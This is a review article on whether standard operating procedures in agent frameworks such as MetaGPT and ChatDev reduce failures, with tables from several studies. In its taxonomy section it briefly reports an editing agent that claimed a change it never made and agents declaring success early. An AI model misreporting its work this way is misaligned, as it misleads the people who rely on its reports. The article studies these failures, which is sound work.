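# Do standard operating procedures reduce failures in language-model agent teams?

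## Agent teams, operating procedures and how failures are counted

A large language model produces text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when software gives it standing instructions, keeps a record of the conversation and lets it act, for example by running code. An agent team is several agents that exchange messages to complete one task. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) define the terms similarly in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and list the usual reasons for building teams: agents can divide a task, work on the pieces in parallel, keep unrelated material out of each other's records and debate an answer. But the open-source teams in their study, which ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (models from 2024 and early 2025), failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks, depending on the system and the benchmark.

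Designers borrowed the standard operating procedure (SOP) from human organisations to reduce failures in agent teams. Laboratories and companies write down how to carry out a routine operation so that everyone does it the same way. The US Environmental Protection Agency says on its page *Quality Management* that using such documents consistently reduces effort and errors and makes data easier to compare.

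*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a framework that runs agents as a simulated software company. The aim was to address several problems. Agents that play roles can drift into idle chatter; in the paper's example, a product manager and an architect exchange greetings and talk about lunch. Information can decay as it passes from agent to agent, as in the game of telephone. And when one agent invents a fact, the next may build on it, so a small error cascades. The analogy with human organisations is loose, since the Agency's procedures govern routines and a software team faces a different program each time. But the team still repeats the same stages of settling what the customer wants, then designing, writing and testing the program.

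### One chess game, two ways of working

Cemri and colleagues set agent teams tasks such as "Write me a two-player chess game playable in the terminal", a plain text window for typing commands. A team of three agents told only to cooperate might start with one agent suggesting an eight-by-eight grid. Another stores each square as a pair of numbers, but the third writes an input routine that expects "e2". No agent is assigned to list the rules of chess, so the team may overlook castling. Once a board appears on the screen, one agent announces success and the others congratulate it. The team has no stopping condition, so it may stop with half the rules missing or continue through rounds of thanks. This example is hypothetical, but Hong and colleagues cite earlier systems whose agents repeated instructions or fell into endless loops of messages.

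In a team with a procedure like MetaGPT's, a product manager agent turns the same request into a requirements document, which for chess might list alternating turns, the legal moves of each piece and the detection of checkmate. An architect agent uses this document to derive a list of files and an interface list, which might specify that every function receives squares in the form "e2". A project manager agent divides the work. An engineer agent writes the code, runs it, receives the error messages and tries again, in a loop called executable feedback. A tester agent writes test cases. Each point where one agent's output becomes another's input is a handoff, and the procedure specifies which document the first agent must pass on.

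Such a procedure has four parts. Roles determine who does what, and an agent's role specification is the part of its instructions that states its duties, limits and authority. The order of work determines who acts when, and when the team stops. Message formats determine what a handoff contains. A structured message must follow a set form, as the interface list does. Verification steps check work before the team accepts it, through review, tests or both. Designers can combine these parts freely. A team can have roles but no fixed order, or a fixed order within which agents chat freely, and a single agent can run tests without a team. MetaGPT introduced all four parts at once, so a good result for the whole system doesn't show which part caused it.

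### Baselines, ablations and Pass@1

According to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, an agent team's advantage may come from the collaboration, the coordination protocol, the wording of the role prompts or simply the extra computation that several agents use. They ask for strong baselines, equal computing budgets and ablations.

A baseline is the system against which researchers compare a new one, for instance the same model working alone. An ablation removes one part of a system to measure what that part adds to the rest. In one ablation, Hong and colleagues ran their engineer agent alone and then with various combinations of the other roles. If two parts do the same job, removing either one changes little, and both can look useless. Removing a role also removes its messages and its computation, so an ablation of roles does not isolate the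 effect of dividing the labour.

For short programming problems the usual score is Pass@1, the share of problems solved by the first program generated. HumanEval, a common benchmark, has 164 such problems, each with tests that decide whether a program counts as correct. Hong and colleagues use the general form, in which a system generates *n* programs for a problem and *c* of them pass:

$$\text{Pass@}k \text{ for one problem} = 1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{n-c-i}{n-i}$$

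Each factor is the chance that the next program drawn at random from the *n* also fails, so the product is the probability that all *k* fail. Subtracting it from one gives the probability that at least one passes, and a benchmark's score is the average of this probability over its problems. If three of ten programs pass, Pass@1 for that problem is 0.3 and Pass@2 is about 0.53. The measure suits small functions whose correctness a few tests can establish. A chess game has no such tests, so someone has to play it to see whether it works.

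### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri and colleagues built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) to classify how runs fail, which a success rate does not show. It sorts 14 types of error, called failure modes, into three categories: system design (44.2% of observed failures), misalignment between agents (about 32%) and task verification (23.5%).

| Category | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share |
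|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The result breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent oversteps or neglects its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Agents redo finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent reverts to an earlier state of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Unawareness of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
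| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without cause | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear data | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The team drifts to another objective | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back what another needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | Advice arrives and has no effect | 1.9% |
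| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | A necessary check is missing or partial | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check fails to validate the work properly | 9.1% |

The 14 shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all labels, not of runs. They also depend on which runs were included. Of the 1,642 runs, 200 came from teams using CodeLlama-7b, a small model from 2023, and 196 of those repeated steps. MetaGPT teams using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a stronger model, repeated steps in 35 of 100 runs. The 15.7% share for step repetition is therefore partly due to the inclusion of a weak model.

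Five of the failure modes relate most directly to procedures. Step repetition is the most common. Unawareness of termination conditions often looks similar, because the conversation continues without progress. In one recorded run, an agent explained that a maths problem lacked the information needed to solve it, and its partner kept telling it to continue. Premature termination is the opposite fault. An editing agent working on Flask, a web framework, reported a change it had never made to the file.

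The remaining two concern checks. Cemri and colleagues classify a chess program from ChatDev, another simulated software company, under incomplete verification. The program compiled and went through the review phases, but no agent had checked it against the rules of chess, and bugs made it unusable. Incorrect verification means a check was done but went wrong. In one case, an agent examined another agent's correct answer of 49 hours, agreed with it, and then submitted its own answer of 14.

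These two modes are hard to tell apart. In a MetaGPT run on the chess task, the coder wrote movement rules for pawns but left only a comment in place of the rules for the other pieces. The printed tests for the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king each confirm one permitted move, so a program that allowed every move would pass them all. Cemri and colleagues label this incorrect verification, although their description of it, missing coverage of the rules, fits incomplete verification at least as well. It is therefore safer to compare totals for the whole verification category than counts for each mode.

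### How the labels were made

Six experts developed the taxonomy by reading 150 traces (complete records of runs) from five frameworks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and the experts noted kinds of failure until further reading yielded no new ones. Three annotators then labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, on 15 traces in all.

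Cemri and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. Two people who label at random by tossing fair coins will agree half the time, as *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* illustrates. Kappa removes that portion:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *P<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The orthopaedic study *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* classes values above 0.80 as almost perfect and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, though the cut-offs are arbitrary. The three annotators reached 0.88 in their final rounds, when they had just rewritten the definitions together. Human agreement was 0.79 on two systems that were not used to develop the taxonomy.

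Labelling all 1,642 traces by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used OpenAI's o1 for most of them, giving it each trace, the definitions and some labelled examples. For 1,432 of the traces, there are only o1's labels. Against expert labels on held-out traces, o1 scored 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. Together these figures imply chance agreement of about 74%, presumably because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so a rater who keeps answering "absent" will usually be right. The model missed 23% of the experts' labels, and about one in six of its own labels had no matching expert label. Its labels are accurate enough to compare large groups of runs, but not to judge a difference of a few labels between two small groups.

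Later work gives some support to this kind of judge. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult a stronger model, a human check matched a MAST-based judge on the main failure mode in 35 of 40 runs. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) gives reason for caution, though it studied reasoning errors in eleven languages, not agent teams. Its raters agreed closely on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.854 to 0.932) but only weakly on the category of error (0.049 to 0.348). When the researchers gave the same judge model the human raters' instructions word for word, its agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Failure counts are therefore reasonably comparable when they come from one judge using one set of definitions, but much less so when they come from studies that each wrote their own judge instructions.

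### Successful runs with failure labels

Task success and the number of failure labels measure different things. Cemri and colleagues had a judge label 30 runs each of ChatDev and MetaGPT without seeing the outcomes, and successful runs received failure labels too. In ChatDev, incorrect verification occurred in 20% of the successful runs and 25% of the failed ones. In MetaGPT, agents disobeyed the task specification in a third of the successful runs but only a sixth of the failed ones.

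Cemri and colleagues describe some failure modes as more fatal than others because unawareness of termination conditions and information withholding occurred almost exclusively in failed runs. Their percentages represent very few cases. Unawareness of termination conditions, for example, occurred in two of 20 failed ChatDev runs and two of 18 failed MetaGPT runs, which is too few to rank failure modes by how much damage they do.

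In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) combined 1,048 of the MAST traces with 780 others and found local errors that did not individually decide the outcome in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. They then resumed runs from the point of an error, once with the original step and once with a corrected one. For MetaGPT teams answering multiple-choice questions, the correction raised the share of failed runs that ended in success from 1.0% to 47.2%. In three of the seven configurations, it brought no clear gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, so part of the improvement may have come from a stronger model's help rather than from removing the error. Still, some local errors that look harmless evidently lead teams to fail.

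In debate teams, agents answer a question separately and then revise their answers after seeing each other's replies. These teams show the same overlap more clearly. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, while failures to recover from an error appeared in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones. Adding a hierarchy made these teams switch back and forth between answers less but did not change their overall failure rate. A rule can therefore change how often each failure mode occurs without making the team succeed more often.

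Researchers disagree about how standard operating procedures affect agent teams. Some think procedures prevent coordination failures, because fixed roles, documents and checks remove opportunities for misunderstanding. Others think they help only modestly, because agents that follow better rules still misread tasks and pass faulty work. A third group thinks procedures shift failures to a later stage or change their form. These views can all be true, since the same procedure could remove most of a team's coordination errors, raise its success rate by a few points and add new mistakes at the final check.

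## The case that procedures prevent failures: MetaGPT's roles and documents

Hong and colleagues trace many failures of agent teams to the way agents talk to each other. Most frameworks of 2023 let agents communicate in ordinary language without a set form, so a task can change as it passes between them, as in the telephone game. Suppose a user wants a Snake game that runs in a browser. If the first agent mentions only "a Snake game", the second may reasonably choose a library for desktop programs, and the third will then write correct code for the wrong platform.

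MetaGPT's remedy is to replace conversation between agents with documents. Each role fills in a form with set headings. A heading for the platform would make the first agent state it, and the form has no place for greetings. A document also gives the next agent something definite to check, so an error should be caught at the handoff where it arises. Hong and colleagues write that the documents contain all necessary information. That is the aim of the design, and whether the documents achieve it depends on what the agents write under the headings.

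In 2023 the telephone game was only an analogy, since Hong and colleagues did not measure how much information agents lose. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) turned the game into an experiment by repeatedly translating a document through a series of languages and back to the original, using either one model throughout or a randomly drawn model at each step. The repeated generation did distort the information. But *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a set of five studies on chains of AI agents, still described how information changes along such chains as little understood. The parallel with a software team is also loose, because an architect should add to a text rather than reproduce it as a translator should.

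### From a short request to a tested program

MetaGPT's five agents work one after another on a user's request, which may be as short as "Create a snake game." Each agent's instructions give it a name, a profile, a goal and constraints. Each agent also has the tools for its job. The product manager can search the web, for example, and the engineer can run code.

In Hong and colleagues' worked example, the product manager's requirements document has headings for the original request, the product's goals, user stories (sentences of the form "As a user, I want..."), competing products and a pool of requirements to implement. The architect's system design lists the files and interfaces, explains which libraries the program will use, defines the data structures and includes a diagram of which parts of the program call which. The design's last heading is for anything unclear, so an agent with a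 doubt has a place to record it.

The project manager lists one task for each code file, and the engineer writes the files with the names and functions that the architect defined. The tester, called the QA (quality assurance) engineer in MetaGPT, then writes unit tests and looks for bugs. Unit tests are short programs that each check one piece of the code.

The worked example also shows that documents can be complete and well formed but describe the wrong program. The user asked for a drawing app, but the printed requirements document describes a colour meter that reports the colour under the mouse pointer. Even the heading for the original request mentions the colour meter. The architect designed that program and wrote, under the heading for unclear points, that the requirement was clear. The final screenshot shows a drawing app, so Hong and colleagues probably mixed documents from two runs,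 but checking the format of either document would still not have revealed the error.

The tests in the example also cover little. One checks that the colour starts as black, and the other sets the colour to white and reads it back. Neither opens the colour chooser, which is the part a user would click on.

### The message pool and the feedback loop

The agents publish their documents in a shared message pool that any of them can read. Each role subscribes to certain kinds of message, so agents don't have to search the growing pool for what is relevant to them. The architect, for example, follows the product manager's requirements and can mostly ignore what the QA engineer writes. An agent acts only when every document it depends on is in the pool, so the engineer cannot start coding against an interface that does not exist yet. This rule also determines whose turn it is, so the agents don't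 have to discuss it.

In the telephone game, messages decay because each player hears only the previous player. MetaGPT's shared pool lets the engineer go back to the requirements document instead of relying on the architect's reading of it, which strict forms alone would not allow. A team could use either the pool or the forms without the other, but Hong and colleagues introduced both together, so their results cannot separate the two effects. Sharing the requirements document also makes the product manager a weak point. Later agents compare their work with that document, so if the product manager misreads the user, that work can pass every comparison and still be wrong.

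MetaGPT's agents still produced faulty code when they worked from documents. In the first versions, agents reviewed the code by reading it and overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues then added executable feedback, in which the engineer agent writes and runs unit tests. If a test fails, the engineer compares the error with the requirements, the design and the existing files, and revises the code. The loop ends when the tests pass or after three retries. Because the same agent writes the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, and the tests will then pass.

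### Seven small programs

To test the whole system, Hong and colleagues assembled SoftwareDev, a set of 70 software tasks. They compared MetaGPT with other frameworks on seven of them: five simple games (Snake, 2048, Flappy Bird, a brick breaker and a tank battle), a program that displays spreadsheets and one that manages customer records. People rated each program's executability from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the manual corrections it needed, such as adding a missing import. Each correction could cover up to three lines of code. Three general-purpose frameworks, AutoGPT, LangChain and AgentVerse, scored 1 on every task. The closest competitor was ChatDev, whose agents complete each stage through dialogue.

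| Average per program | ChatDev | MetaGPT without feedback | MetaGPT with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Human corrections | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Running time (seconds) | 762 | 503 | 541 |
| Tokens (word fragments processed) | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |

The full MetaGPT system scored 1.50 points higher than ChatDev on executability, and 1.42 of those points were there before executable feedback was added. It also needed 1.67 fewer corrections per program, but 1.42 of that reduction came with feedback. Taken at face value, the rest of the system made the programs work, and running the code then removed small faults. This makes sense because an agreed interface keeps the parts of a program compatible, while an error message points straight to a missing import.

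MetaGPT used 62% more tokens than ChatDev and wrote more than three times as much code. Hong and colleagues count this as higher productivity because each line took half as many tokens, but a longer program is not necessarily a better one. Their conference slides also make the system look slightly better than it is by listing an executability of 3.75 next to a running time of 503 seconds. The first figure is from the version with feedback and the second from the version without it.

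The average ratings are less firm than their two decimal places suggest. Seven whole-number ratings cannot average 2.25, 3.67 or 3.75, so these averages must come from a different number of ratings. The appendix gives one rating per task for the same seven tasks, and these average 2.1 for ChatDev and 3.9 for MetaGPT. ChatDev matched MetaGPT on the spreadsheet program and came within a point on Snake and Flappy Bird. It did worst on 2048 and the brick breaker, where it scored 1 and MetaGPT scored 4. Hong and colleagues do not report how many people rated the programs, or whether the raters knew which system had written them. Still, the difference between the two systems is large in both sets of figures, and the small inconsistencies do not account for it.

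The evidence is much weaker on how much of the improvement comes from documents and how much from feedback. Hong and colleagues also ran the version without feedback on all 70 tasks. Its average executability was 3.36, which suggests that the seven comparison tasks were a little easier than the rest. Excluding programs that failed completely, it needed only 0.51 corrections per program, far fewer than the 2.25 reported for the same version on the seven tasks and fewer even than the 0.83 reported for the full system. Leaving out failed programs and using a different mix of tasks may explain some of this, but the drop from 2.25 to 0.83 is weak evidence of what feedback contributes.

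A program could also receive a 4 without working as delivered. The Snake and brick breaker programs produced without feedback each received a 4, although each needed a fix for a TypeError, which Python raises when an operation is applied to the wrong type of data. The raters apparently judged them after someone had fixed them.

Hong and colleagues also tested how much the user has to specify. For five tasks they wrote longer requests, averaging 42 words instead of 13, and executability rose only from 3.8 to 4.0. The small gain fits the idea that the product manager agent fills in what the user leaves out. But GPT-4 had presumably learned the rules of a brick breaker game in training, and a score of 3.8 leaves little room for improvement.

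### Adding the roles one at a time

The role ablation is the most direct evidence that dividing the work helps. It covers two tasks and leaves out the QA engineer.

| Agents | Executability | Corrections | Lines of code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | 83 | $0.915 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | 112 | $1.059 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | 143 | $1.204 |
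| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | 205 | $1.251 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | 191 | $1.385 |

As the team grew from one agent to four, executability rose from the bottom of the scale to the top, and corrections fell by three quarters. The architect and the project manager seem to depend on each other. When added to a team of an engineer and a product manager, the architect alone raised executability by half a point, the project manager alone did not raise it, and the two together raised it by two points. A plausible reason is that a task list helps more when the design already specifies which files should exist.

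With only two tasks, however, a one-point change in one program moves the average by half a point, and the architect's separate contribution is no larger than that. The improvement from 1.0 to 4.0 is stronger evidence, because raters judged both programs useless before and flawless after. But the added roles also brought extra messages and computation, and the cost per run rose by half.

The ablation therefore does not test the central claim, that documents work better than dialogue. A direct test would keep the same model, roles, order of work and feedback loop, but have the agents settle each stage in conversation. *MetaGPT* contains no such experiment in its main text or appendix. The comparison with ChatDev is the nearest substitute, but the two systems also differ in their roles, prompts and order of work.

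In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) object to comparisons of whole frameworks in general, because better tools or more careful engineering can raise a score even if the procedure adds nothing. They also consider the SoftwareDev tasks "toy projects", too simple to show how a framework would perform in real development.

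MetaGPT's results also depend on the underlying model. On five SoftwareDev tasks, it averaged 3.8 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open model for programming. The same procedure produced nearly flawless programs with GPT-4 and mostly broken ones with DeepSeek Coder. Hong and colleagues do not name the model that ran ChatDev in the comparison, so a weaker model could explain part of ChatDev's lower score.

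### Short problems with automatic tests

HumanEval and MBPP, a collection of 427 short Python tasks, use automatic tests, which avoid the problem of human ratings. MetaGPT reached a Pass@1 of 85.9% on HumanEval and 87.7% on MBPP, which Hong and colleagues reported as the best results at the time. Executable feedback accounted for 4.2 points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP.

How much the rest of the procedure contributed depends on the baseline. Hong and colleagues compare the HumanEval score with the 67% that OpenAI published for GPT-4, an improvement of almost 19 points. For a stricter comparison in their appendix, they ran GPT-4 alone five times under each of three conditions. It averaged 72.4% with the plain benchmark prompt and 81.2% when they extracted the code from its replies before testing it. Adding an instruction to reply only with Python code gave 80.0%.

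MetaGPT without feedback scored half a point above the 81.2%, a difference of less than one of HumanEval's 164 problems. So nearly all of MetaGPT's advantage over a well-handled single model on this benchmark came from running the code, and the roles and documents added almost nothing to the score.

MetaGPT's 85.9% on HumanEval is weak evidence about larger programs. A HumanEval problem already specifies the function's name, its inputs and what it should return. With only one function to write, there are no interfaces between parts to get wrong, and a requirements document mostly repeats the problem. The score therefore neither supports nor refutes the argument for documents. The evidence in favour of roles and documents is limited to the seven programs and the two-task ablation.

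### Later tests of MetaGPT

All of these results date from 2023. Other researchers have since tested MetaGPT on newer models, using automatic or objective checks, and it has done much worse.

Zhang, Liu and Xiao (2025), in *MetaAgent*, had MetaGPT write five programs with GPT-4o and checked four things in each, including whether the program opened, whether its functions were complete and whether its controls worked. MetaGPT passed seven of the 20 checks (35%). Four of the programs had also been tested in 2023, when MetaGPT scored a 4 on each. In the 2025 test, 2048 and Snake each passed one check, the brick breaker passed three and the spreadsheet program passed none. Zhang and colleagues chose the checks themselves and were testing a competing framework, which passed 85%. They attribute MetaGPT's failures to its linear order, which gives a later agent no way to send work back to an earlier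 stage. A newer model should not have made the same games worse, so the 2023 raters may have been generous.

MetaGPT's worst results come from *E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which gave six models 46 web projects with 244 detailed requirements and tested the programs by imitating a user's clicks and typing. A requirement counted as met only if all its tests passed. MetaGPT met none of the requirements with four of the models and did best with Claude Haiku 4.5, meeting 5.4%. With that model, ChatDev met 44.7%, and a single prompt without a team met 48.7%.

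Poor coordination alone probably does not explain a gap of this size. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT passed 0.17% of the individual tests, against 61% for the single prompt, yet in Zhang and colleagues' tests, MetaGPT with GPT-4o produced a brick breaker game that mostly worked. The E2EDev tests find buttons and fields by fixed labels that the requirements specify. If MetaGPT's agents drop these labels while rewriting the request, nearly every test will fail, even for a program that a person could use. That would still be a failure of the framework, since its documents are meant to pass such details between agents. In Liu and colleagues' more general explanation for staged teams, sharing too much context makes the key details hard to find, but sharing too little weakens the influence of earlier design decisions on the code.

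On much larger programs, MetaGPT had no clear lead over ChatDev. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RPG*, asked both teams to recreate six well-known Python projects, including the data library pandas, from descriptions with altered names. They measured the share of the original's functional categories that appeared in the new version and the share of tests passed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, MetaGPT covered 16.6% of the categories and passed 4.5% of the tests, while ChatDev covered 18.3% and passed 2.6%. With Qwen3-Coder, MetaGPT covered 17.1% and passed 3.2%, while ChatDev covered 22.1% and passed 6.9%. Any large advantage of documents over dialogue should have appeared here, because these programs have many parts that must fit together.

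Luo and colleagues draw a lesson more favourable to structure. MetaGPT's documents are still largely ordinary prose, which can be ambiguous even under fixed headings. Their own system instead plans a program as a graph that ties each feature to a file, a function and the data it exchanges with other parts. With o3-mini, it covered 81.5% and passed 69.7%. The system also writes tests before the code and allows many rounds of debugging for each function, so these results can't be credited to the graph alone. Still, MetaGPT's document formats may have been too loose, and stricter ones might do what Hong and colleagues hoped.

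Zeng and colleagues also provide some support for the view that procedures prevent failures. They built three agent systems on the same tools, to keep engineering differences from distorting the comparison, and tested them on 50 recent Python projects. The best systems met about half of the requirements. They failed mainly by leaving out requirements and checking their own work inadequately; wrong code was a smaller problem. Splitting up the task and collaborating helped when the design was good and hurt when it was poor. A requirements document and a testing stage therefore target the right errors, even if MetaGPT's versions do not reliably prevent them.

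### What became of the framework

Hong and colleagues made MetaGPT open source in June 2023 with the slogan "Code = SOP(Team)". The paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their later work includes AFlow, which generates workflows automatically. DeepWisdom, the company behind the framework, launched a commercial version called MGX in February 2025 and renamed it Atoms in January 2026.

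According to Cheng, in *From MetaGPT to Atoms*, DeepWisdom's commercial product still has agents in roles such as researcher, product manager and engineer, while the company's research has turned to assigning roles and routing tasks dynamically. Its researchers thus no longer assume that people must write the whole procedure in advance. Development of the open-source version has slowed. In May 2026, beam's *Is FoundationAgents/MetaGPT still actively maintained?* dated the last change to the code to 21 January.

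## Ordered conversation and software process models: ChatDev and SOEN-101

MetaGPT's designers blamed free conversation for much of the trouble in agent teams and replaced it with documents. ChatDev, also from 2023, keeps the conversation but sets which two agents talk, in what order the pairs meet, what each pair has to decide and when it must stop. Qian, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Communicative Agents for Software Development*, give two reasons why a model that writes a whole program in one go makes mistakes. The request is too general to guide any single decision, and nobody questions the model's decisions. The results include empty functions, hidden bugs and missing dependencies (outside code the program needs to run). In a chain of small conversations, each decision has its own question, and a second agent can object to the answer.

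### A chain of two-agent chats

ChatDev follows the waterfall model, in which a software team finishes each phase before starting the next. The phases are design, coding and testing, and the first version had a fourth for writing the manual. Each phase consists of short chats between an instructor, who sets the task, and an assistant, who proposes a solution. During design, an agent playing the chief executive asks the chief product officer what kind of product to build, then settles the programming language with the chief technology officer. The chief technology officer then instructs the programmer. Later, a reviewer reads the code and discusses it with the programmer, and a tester runs it and reports any errors.

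Each chat has only two agents, so they don't have to negotiate turns. Both see the full record of the current chat but only the newest version of the code, which keeps discarded drafts out of the discussion.

The chats also have explicit stopping conditions, which directly address two common failure modes in MAST, step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions. A chat ends when the assistant signals agreement by writing its conclusion in a prescribed form, such as a line giving the product type as a desktop application. In an updated version from June 2024, a chat also ends when two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. When agents agreed but forgot the signal, the first version opened a new chat, showed the assistant the whole record and asked it to summarize the decision.

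The signals were unreliable. When Liu and colleagues ran ChatDev on six models in 2025, many chats continued after the agents had nothing left to settle, often until they reached the turn limit. To choose a programming language, the assistant only had to write a tag and the language's name on one line, but models frequently wrote the tag followed by "Finish", which the software did not accept. The small model Qwen2.5-7B often carried on to the limit of 20 turns. In code review every model hit the limit, in some cases because of a stray space around the closing line.

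### Asking before answering

ChatDev's other main technique is communicative dehallucination. Normally, the assistant responds directly to the instructor's instructions. With this technique, it first asks the instructor for any missing details, then gives its formal answer.

Suppose a tester agent and a programmer agent are working on gomoku, the five-in-a-row board game. The tester runs the program, Python stops with a missing-module error, and the tester tells the programmer to fix the missing dependency. If the programmer answers at once, it has to guess which package to import and may name one that does not exist. If it follows the rule, it first asks for the exact name of the module and the part of the program that calls it. The tester copies both from the error message, the programmer adds the import, and the tester runs the game again.

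In the first version, the two agents briefly swapped roles. The instructor asked which functions were still empty, then switched back and told the programmer to write them. Qian and colleagues added this step because programmer agents that saw only the raw error messages made changes that did not follow from those messages.

The device suits the faults that ChatDev's agents mostly dealt with. Missing modules made up 46% of the errors in the testing chats, and unwritten functions made up 35% of the issues in code review. Both faults are small and local, and one agent can usually tell the other exactly what it needs to know. Asking the instructor helps less when the instructor doesn't know the answer either, as when the programmer is writing a chess game and no agent has thought of castling.

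### ChatDev's evaluation

Qian and colleagues tested the 2024 version of ChatDev on tasks from SRDD, a collection of 1,200 short software descriptions generated by a language model. They compared it with MetaGPT and with GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the program in one pass, and ran all three on GPT-3.5 with the same settings.

They scored the programs automatically. Completeness is the share of programs without placeholders such as "TODO" in the code. Executability is the share that run. Consistency compares the code with the task description by turning each into a list of numbers and measuring how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The overall score multiplies the three:

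$$\text{Quality} = \text{Completeness} \times \text{Executability} \times \text{Consistency}$$

| | GPT-Engineer | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.502 | 0.483 | 0.560 |
| Executability | 0.358 | 0.415 | 0.880 |
| Consistency | 0.789 | 0.760 | 0.802 |
| Quality | 0.142 | 0.152 | 0.395 |
| Running time (seconds) | 16 | 154 | 148 |
| Tokens | 7,183 | 29,279 | 22,949 |
| Lines of code | 70 | 153 | 144 |

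ChatDev's quality score is 2.6 times MetaGPT's, and executability alone accounts for a factor of 2.1. So the table mainly shows that ChatDev's programs start. It doesn't show that they do what the user wanted. A chess program that opens and contains no placeholders would get full marks on the first two measures even if it let every piece move anywhere.

People also compared the programs in pairs and preferred ChatDev's to MetaGPT's 88% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred ChatDev's 57% of the time. These comparisons are better evidence, but a program that won't start presumably loses to one that does, so the preferences may partly reflect the same difference in executability.

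Hu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Collaboration Networks for Software Development*, later compared the automatic measures with the judgments of two engineers, who used the finished programs and checked whether each requirement was met. The engineers' judgments correlated at 0.30 with ChatDev's quality score and 0.26 with consistency, but at 0.99 with the share of requirement tests passed. In one example, a program that met two of its 13 requirements scored 0.89 on the older measures.

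### Removing phases, questions and roles

Qian and colleagues cut the chain short at different points, and separately removed dehallucination and the agents' roles.

| Version of ChatDev | Completeness | Executability | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after coding | 0.410 | 0.770 | 0.251 |
| Stops after code completion | 0.625 | 0.740 | 0.369 |
| Stops after code review | 0.575 | 0.810 | 0.372 |
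| Full chain | 0.560 | 0.880 | 0.395 |
| Full chain without dehallucination | 0.470 | 0.840 | 0.309 |
| Full chain without roles | 0.540 | 0.580 | 0.221 |

Quality rises with each phase, as Qian and colleagues point out, but most of the rise comes from code completion, in which agents fill in functions that the first draft left empty. Completeness is measured by the absence of such gaps, so filling them was almost certain to raise the quality score. Code review added 0.003 and testing 0.024. Together they raised executability from 0.74 to 0.88, but completeness fell, so the agents may have fixed some crashes by removing code. ChatDev's lead over MetaGPT did not depend on these later phases, since even the version that stopped after coding scored higher than MetaGPT.

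Removing the roles from the agents' instructions hurt performance the most. The same number of agents still held the same chats, so this is a cleaner test of roles than MetaGPT's ablation, which removed whole agents.

But a role description contains advice as well as a job title. The programmer agent built graphical interfaces when told to prefer them, and command-line programs otherwise. The reviewer agent found more bugs when told to be careful about them, and otherwise made only general remarks. The ablation therefore shows that the wording of the instructions matters, but a single agent given the same advice one step at a time might have gained just as much. The interface example also doesn't explain the drop in executability, because command-line programs should be easier to run than graphical ones.

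### Two papers with opposite winners

Hong and colleagues' raters gave MetaGPT 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25 for executability on a four-point scale. Qian and colleagues found the opposite order on a measure with the same name, with ChatDev at 0.88 and MetaGPT at 0.41. Several differences between the tests could have contributed to this conflict.

One difference between the studies is the underlying model. Hong and colleagues' headline results for MetaGPT came from GPT-4, whereas Qian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 throughout. MetaGPT's executability fell by a full point when Hong and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5. The studies also had different standards for whether a program worked. Hong and colleagues' raters gave full marks to some programs that first needed a manual fix, but a missing import is enough to fail an automatic check. The tasks differed too. Five of Hong and colleagues' seven programs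 were well-known games, which a model can largely write from memory.

None of these differences is clearly large enough to reverse the order. Even with GPT-3.5, MetaGPT stayed ahead of ChatDev in Hong and colleagues' ratings and needed no more manual fixes than ChatDev did. The frameworks were also changing quickly. ChatDev took 410 seconds per program in its first published version, 762 in Hong and colleagues' test and 148 in its own later test. Each team probably compared its newest version with an older or less carefully configured copy of its rival.

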